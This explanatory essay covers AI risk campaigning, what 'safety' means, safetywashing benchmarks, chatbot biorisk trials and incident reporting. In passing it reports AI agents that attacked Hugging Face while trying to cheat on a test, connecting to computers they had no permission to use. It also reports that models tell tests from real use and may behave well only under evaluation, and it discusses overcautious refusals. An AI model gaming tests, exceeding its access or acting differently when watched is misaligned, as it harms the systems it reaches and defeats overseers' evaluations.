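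John Sherman, a former television producer who campaigns about the risk of extinction from AI, wants ordinary people rather than "strangers from a foreign land" to speak in their communities. Trippenbach and colleagues cite election research going back to the 1940s, which found that voters took their lead mainly from people they knew. Local speakers can still damage a cause, as Sherman's case shows. The Center for AI Safety hired him to run its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips emerged in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He later said he regretted the language.

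### Whether to start with familiar harms

Sherman told Transformer that extinction is his main concern, but that campaigners "have to take side roads to get to the destination". He wants to reach people who are worried about their children or about a data centre next door. Alex McCoy of Humans First similarly thinks that jobs, surveillance and children are the subjects that will draw a crowd to a protest. He calls them "symptoms" of the underlying problem, which he sees as a few unaccountable investors and executives gathering enormous power.

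The American survey and the British trial both suggest that they are right about what gets people's attention. It is less clear that concern about present problems leads to concern about catastrophic ones. Someone who joins a campaign over her electricity bill may well leave once the bill comes down. Engagious began its research with Sherman's idea, expecting that talk of present problems would give speakers the credibility to raise catastrophic ones. In the first round that wasn't enough, and people found catastrophe believable only when the script included the attack on Hugging Face.

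Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building any popular movement. He fears it would eventually stop campaigning on extinction risk, and that the demands that draw crowds, such as a ban on new data centres, often make poor policy. He thinks the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could lose both. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the groups that take part will shape the result. Advocates who refuse allies may get nothing, since the public ranks extinction last among its worries about AI.

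Campaigning on familiar harms can also hide a group's main concern. Suppose a father joins a group to protect children from chatbots, then discovers that its organisers mainly fear superintelligence and chose to focus on children because the subject tested well. He could reasonably feel used, and he might stop believing what they told him about chatbots. Critics have already made this kind of accusation against Humans First, McCoy's own group, over effective altruists' role in founding it. None of the message tests measured how such a discovery affects trust, so the size of the risk is unknown.

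Whether this approach is dishonest depends mostly on what the campaign asks for. A campaigner who fears extinction can honestly talk about children while asking for a law that protects them. He misleads people if he talks about lost jobs to win support for testing models for bioweapons, because the tests won't save anyone's job. He has little reason to hide his main concern. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading about extinction didn't consistently make people care less about present harms, so he can probably mention both. Engagious found that people supported all six policies it tested whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so he may not need to frighten them.

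### Persuading people and informing them

A campaigner who picks messages by how well they persuade can end up misinforming people. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of harm, such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. They acknowledge that such stories make the outcome seem more common than it may be, but consider them useful "regardless of how common they may be". Each story may be true, but a parent who hears several could greatly overestimate the danger to her own child, and a campaigner who relies on that mistake is open to the charge of fearmongering.

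The Hugging Face story carries the same risk. Engagious calls it "science fiction becoming science reality", but the agents were only trying to cheat on a test. A listener could wrongly conclude from the script that AI has already tried to attack humanity.

Even an accurate warning may not improve people's judgement. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 500 people saw sample conversations in which a chatbot answered health questions. Some saw only a standard disclaimer, while the others first read cards about the risks of relying on chatbots. Some versions of the cards were specific to health or explained why chatbots make errors. The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, and the health-specific ones lowered it further. But on average, the cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot.

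People who understood AI better were more confident in their decisions if they had read the cards, while those who understood it less lost more trust and gained no confidence. The warnings didn't change people's preference for a chatbot over a web search when they wanted emotional company.

The study is of limited use for judging warnings of catastrophe, because a patient can ask a doctor about a chatbot's answer, but nobody can look up whether AI will cause a disaster. Confidence also isn't the same as accuracy, and some participants may have been right to feel unsure. But the study measured both whether a warning changes how people feel about AI and whether it helps them decide what to do, which campaigners tend to treat as the same question.

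Campaigners could test their messages in a similar way. For instance, after presenting the Hugging Face script, they could ask people what the agents were trying to do and whether anyone was physically hurt. If a new version gained signatures but more people got those answers wrong, it would be more persuasive but less informative.

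## Is "safety" too vague, and how could it be defined more concretely?

"Safety" is too vague for anyone to know what an AI company or campaigner is promising. The word works in medicine and aviation because those fields also have precise rules about which harms count and who checks for them. People who make claims about AI could be just as specific, and some have started to be.

Critics complain that "safety" covers unrelated aims, that people use the word to describe models when the harm depends on how someone uses them, and that companies can apply the label to ordinary improvements.

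### Unrelated aims

A company that calls its new model "safer" may mean that the model is less likely to help someone build a weapon, or only that it declines more jokes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three definitions of AI safety that compete among researchers:

- Preventing or reducing any harm from AI systems.
- Preventing catastrophic harm, mostly from future systems.
- Applying the methods of safety engineering to AI, such as listing the ways a system can fail and estimating how likely each one is.

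They prefer the broadest definition. They point out that a language model produces hate speech and bomb instructions for the same reason: its training text contained both. Limiting the field to future catastrophes would also let companies talk about safety while resisting rules on what they sell today. Limiting it to engineering would exclude theoretical work, such as the argument over whether a very capable system would seek power. They want research to compete on how much harm it prevents, and they want AI companies to stop separating "ethics" and "safety" teams.

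A broad definition of safety is a sensible way to organise research, but it doesn't help much with the charge of censorship. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge, AI safety researchers mostly take it for granted that an outcome is harmful and study how to prevent it. People who accuse chatbots of censorship usually dispute that an offensive joke does harm. A broad definition can't settle that dispute, so anyone making a public claim about safety has to say what harm they mean.

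### Harm depends on use

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, March 2024) that nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may just mention an urgent deadline, while the harmful content is on the linked web page, which the model never sees. A model therefore couldn't reliably refuse to write phishing emails without also refusing to write legitimate ones.

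They make the same argument about biology. Most questions that a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary questions about growing cells or handling DNA, so a model that could never help him would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. When developers rely on the model to judge requests, it therefore helps some criminals and turns away innocent people "like an overzealous censor".

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences outside the model, such as in the software that scans incoming email. They make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also want researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do without it.

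A reply from May 2024, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects that some measures work best inside the model and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since the original essay accepts exceptions and says that training models to refuse isn't useless. The original essay was mainly about misuse, but no user asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face in July 2026, so the models' own behaviour mattered a great deal in that case. The harm also depended on the setting, because a properly isolated test would have contained the agents.

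### Ordinary improvement

Safetywashing means presenting ordinary product or capability work as progress on safety. AlgoSoc (2023) used a similar phrase about the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how easily a company could safetywash in their paper *Safetywashing*. Several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, so this criticism came from inside the field.

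They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense. They then combined these into one capability score per model, using the weighted mix of tests on which the models differ most. They also ranked the models on various safety tests and measured how closely each ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relationship and −100% means the reverse order.

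| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists tricks for getting harmful answers | −31.4% |
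| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, American students' math scores on two college entrance exams have a correlation of 81.5%. A company could therefore raise its scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA by training a bigger model, without doing any safety work. The bigger model would probably also flatter its users more and know more about weapons. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests largely measured general ability.

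An improvement can be valuable even if it correlates highly with capability. For example, fewer foragers will be poisoned if a model makes fewer mistakes about mushrooms. But developers deceive people when they take credit for a safety effort they didn't make, which is why Ren and colleagues wanted them to claim progress on safety only when it went beyond what greater capability would bring anyway.

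Those figures describe models from 2024 or earlier, and later work suggests caution about any one correlation. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. The correlation between general knowledge and the ability to recognise harmless behaviour fell from 0.85 with the first nine models to 0.16 with twenty.

They also found that safety tests for AI agents rank the same models very differently. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, ranked first of 18 on a test that gives better scores for completing less of a harmful task, but last at recognising harmless behaviour as harmless. Its first place may overstate how safe it is, since a model that attempts a harmful task and fails can score as well as one that refuses.

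Even so, real safety work can make a measurable difference. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that training specifically for safe behaviour made agents much less vulnerable than expected from general improvement.

### The same word in medicine and aviation

"Drug safety" covers rashes, overdoses, contaminated batches and young children opening the bottle. Hardly anyone calls the phrase meaningless, because regulators have defined the specific problems it covers. In the United States, a side effect counts as serious if it leads to outcomes such as death, a hospital stay or lasting disability. For airliners, American and European regulators require that any failure likely to destroy the aircraft be extremely improbable, which they take to mean no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

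An airline may decide not to show a film that would offend passengers, but it doesn't treat that decision as a matter of air safety.

AI has few agreed standards of this kind. A commenter on the forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* rightly objected that a metal rod in a car is equally safe whether or not anyone has written a standard for it, but without a standard the driver has no good way of knowing whether it is safe. "AI safety" can remain the name of a field, as long as people who use the term to make promises or demands say what they mean by it each time.

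### The parts of a checkable claim

Suppose a campaigner says that a mushroom-identification app is unsafe. To let other people check this, she would have to supply nine things. (The figures are invented.)

1. The harm. Someone dies or needs a new liver after eating a mushroom that the app called edible.
2. Who suffers it. Amateur foragers and anyone they cook for.
3. How it happens. A user photographs a death cap, the app mistakes it for an edible species, and she trusts the app.
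4. The evidence. When testers tried 1,000 photographs of deadly mushrooms, the app called 12 of them edible.
5. The threshold for action. The company should change the app if it makes this mistake more than once in 1,000 photographs.
6. The measure and its cost. The app should stop calling a species edible if it has a deadly lookalike. Foragers will lose its help with some perfectly good mushrooms.
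7. Who verifies it. A society of mushroom experts repeats the test every year, with photographs that the company hasn't seen.
8. What would prove it wrong. The society's own test finds no more than one such mistake in 1,000 photographs.
9. What it doesn't cover. Wrong names for harmless fungi, and anything the app says about whether foraging should be legal.

People who suspect fearmongering can check the evidence and see what would prove the claim wrong. Those worried about censorship can hold the company to the exclusions if it later removes a political opinion in the name of mushroom safety. Those who suspect regulatory capture can see who would bear the stated cost.

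### Rewriting the bioweapon warning

The claim that "AI could help terrorists make bioweapons" leaves out nearly all the detail needed to define the risk. David Manheim, who studies such risks, said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that "AI bio is not one thing, and biorisk is not one thing." The risk depends on whether the AI is a chatbot that explains a laboratory method or a specialised program that designs proteins, and on whether the user is a lone beginner or a state laboratory.

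News reports often blur the difference between a chatbot giving experts alarming answers and helping a beginner carry out an attack. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) describes experts who got detailed and alarming answers from chatbots while testing them. Unlike an expert, a beginner may not be able to tell which answers are right, and the article notes that an attack would still take considerable expertise.

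Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much chatbots help beginners with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a laboratory to work out for themselves how to do tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that doesn't cause disease. A randomly chosen 77 participants could use the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

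Four of those with chatbots (5.2%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, as did five of those with only the internet (6.6%). This is a null result, because chance could easily produce such a small difference. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. One of the researchers, quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, said the chatbots often quickly gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND's analysis of the transcripts, listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, also found frequent bad advice.

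Still, the trial doesn't rule out that chatbots help. So few people finished that if chatbots had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. By the usual formula, reliably detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take around 600 people. Participants with chatbots also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that a chatbot made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

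Other evidence suggests that AI helps more. On a written test of how to fix failed virus experiments, beginners using AI scored 28%, while leading experts who took parts of it averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times. But a written test doesn't require anyone to keep cells alive, and Hong and colleagues wanted to examine this sort of gap between written tests and lab work.

The age of the tested models also matters. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic claims about what AI can do, calls on researchers to report which model version they tested and how they used it. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

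A checkable version of the warning might read:

A chatbot without safeguards might help a person with little laboratory training make a virus that could start an epidemic, by guiding them through the practical work. In a 2025 trial, chatbots made no clear difference, but the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate, and its models are out of date. Until a larger trial with current models rules out a doubling, developers should block detailed help with making or modifying the viruses on a short, published list, and companies that sell DNA should check their orders against it. A laboratory that takes no money from AI companies should run the larger trial and publish the result. These restrictions will slow some vaccine and drug research, so qualified scientists should be able to apply for access. They do not cover textbook biology, the history of biological weapons or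 arguments about where Covid-19 came from.

This version is less frightening than the original and much easier to argue with, because neither side has to guess what the other means by "safe". A critic could say that developers shouldn't restrict anything until a trial shows real harm. A biosecurity researcher could reply that a doubling is far too high a bar when an epidemic might kill millions.

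Checking DNA orders limits nobody's speech, and it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to put defences outside the model. The American government recently imposed new rules on such orders, and biosecurity experts gave them "tempered praise", according to Homeland Security Newswire's summary. Finding an independent laboratory may be harder. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helped fund the 2025 trial and had a seat on its advisory board, though funders had no authority over the design. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. A sceptic might not accept it as neutral either.

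Advocates should also be clear about what hasn't happened. *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, a Homeland Security Newswire article that takes the danger seriously, says there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a bioweapons project by itself.

### Rewriting a rule about pictures

The rule that led Gemini to draw Black soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms was hidden from the people it affected. Google could instead have published something like this:

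> If you ask for a picture of people without giving their race or sex, our software may add words to your request asking for a mix. We do this because our image model otherwise draws nearly every chief executive as a white man, which leaves out many people who do the job. We add these words only to requests where the unaltered model shows one group more than nine times in ten. If you name a real person, a historical period or a place, we follow the facts instead. The added words appear under each picture, and you can delete them or switch this feature off. You will sometimes get a picture you didn't expect. We do not refuse a request because it names a particular race, and this rule doesn't affect written answers about politics.

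The threshold of nine in ten is invented, but a company could choose one and publish the test results behind it. An outside group could then run the same requests every few months. If the unaltered model already drew a varied set of chief executives, the rule would be unnecessary. The group could also ask for pictures of couples, changing only the ethnicity, and count the refusals. If the software refused white couples more often than Chinese ones, the company would have broken its own rule. Users also need a way to complain, and the company should publish what it changed as a result.

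This wouldn't end the argument, since people would still disagree about what mix is fair. But a user who disliked Google's choice could override it for her own pictures. She also knows whether she is illustrating a history lesson or a recruitment leaflet, and the software may not. It would be better for Google to call this a fairness rule than a safety rule, so that people don't confuse disputes about pictures with disputes about viruses.

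### Company thresholds, expert reports and incident reports

AI companies have written some fairly specific promises. In 2025, 12 of them published or updated documents on how they would manage the risks of more capable models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In many of these promises, the company commits to certain safeguards if a model becomes able to do a certain dangerous thing.

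Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. This definition specifies the harm, who might cause it and roughly how. But OpenAI didn't put a number on "meaningful", and it decides for itself whether a model has reached the level. Aircraft makers, by contrast, don't get to choose their own acceptable rate of crashes. Most such frameworks for AI are still voluntary, though a few governments have begun to turn some of them into law.

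Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices. That is a reasonable precaution given the stakes. But "we couldn't rule it out" is a much weaker claim than "our model can do it", and people who hear only about the precaution may assume the stronger one.

The International AI Safety Report is an attempt to agree on the evidence. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The contributors included critics of how people use the word "safety", with Narayanan as a senior adviser and Kapoor as one of the writers. The 2026 edition covers a narrower set of risks than the previous one, which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues say they wanted to focus on risks from the most capable systems and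 that a United Nations panel would look at the wider ones. By design, the report makes no policy recommendations. Readers can use it to check the evidence for a particular harm, but it doesn't provide a threshold or a measure.

Incident reports describe what has already happened, so they are harder to dismiss as speculation. But California's SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so a similar incident would qualify, if at all, under a separate clause about models that deceive their developers. Aviation has a better system, in which American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA since 1976, so that others can learn from them before anyone dies.

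### Dangers nobody has described

A demand for precision could lead people to look only for dangers they can already describe, as has happened with safety tests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of these tests and found that 170 (81%) were designed to find known problems in predetermined ways. Only two were designed to find unforeseen problems, and about a third came with a statement of what they left out.

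Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, but they may act too late if they wait for proof.

One answer is to ask for precision only from people who want others to do something. A researcher can spend years on a vague worry without restricting anybody, and some of the most useful research starts with one. A campaigner who wants a law, or a company that wants to refuse a request, should give the public more detail.

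A rule can also specify a precise response without predicting the cause. A company could promise to halt a test and tell an outside evaluator whenever an agent connects to a computer it has no permission to use. It could have written this rule without foreseeing that hundreds of agents would cooperate on an attack, or why. Such a rule would still miss dangers that don't trigger it, so somebody has to keep looking for unfamiliar ones.

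### Meeting the target and missing the point

Companies can also satisfy a narrow measure without making anything safer. Wang and colleagues found an example in R-Judge, a test in which a model reads 571 records of AI agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. About 53% are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time couldn't tell the two kinds apart, but it would score 0.69 out of 1 on the test's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

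The remedy is to count both kinds of mistake, treating unsafe material as safe and treating safe material as unsafe. The same program would score 0.5, no better than a coin toss, on a measure that averages the share of unsafe records caught and the share of safe records cleared. China's technical standard for chatbots, whatever one thinks of its politics, also limits both kinds of mistake.

A good score may also be a poor guide to how much harm reaches the public. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on a type of request by how common such requests are in real conversations. In their data, an older Claude model failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 15.2% of those for sexual content. Requests for sexual content were also over 100 times as common. By their formula, the model would produce unwanted sexual content about once in 110 conversations and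 harmful material on self-harm about once in 90,000. (Their table gives a much lower figure for sexual content, which seems to be a mistake.) The formula doesn't account for the severity of each failure, and one bad answer about suicide may matter more than hundreds of obscene stories.

Models can also undermine tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so a model might behave well only while it is being tested. Developers may also be reluctant to look hard for problems. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company that finds a way to misuse its model, and cannot prevent it, must then admit that it is releasing the model anyway. They therefore want outsiders to lead such tests. They also think a criminal is easier to spot from hundreds of past requests than from any single one, and want companies to publish reports on the misuse they find.
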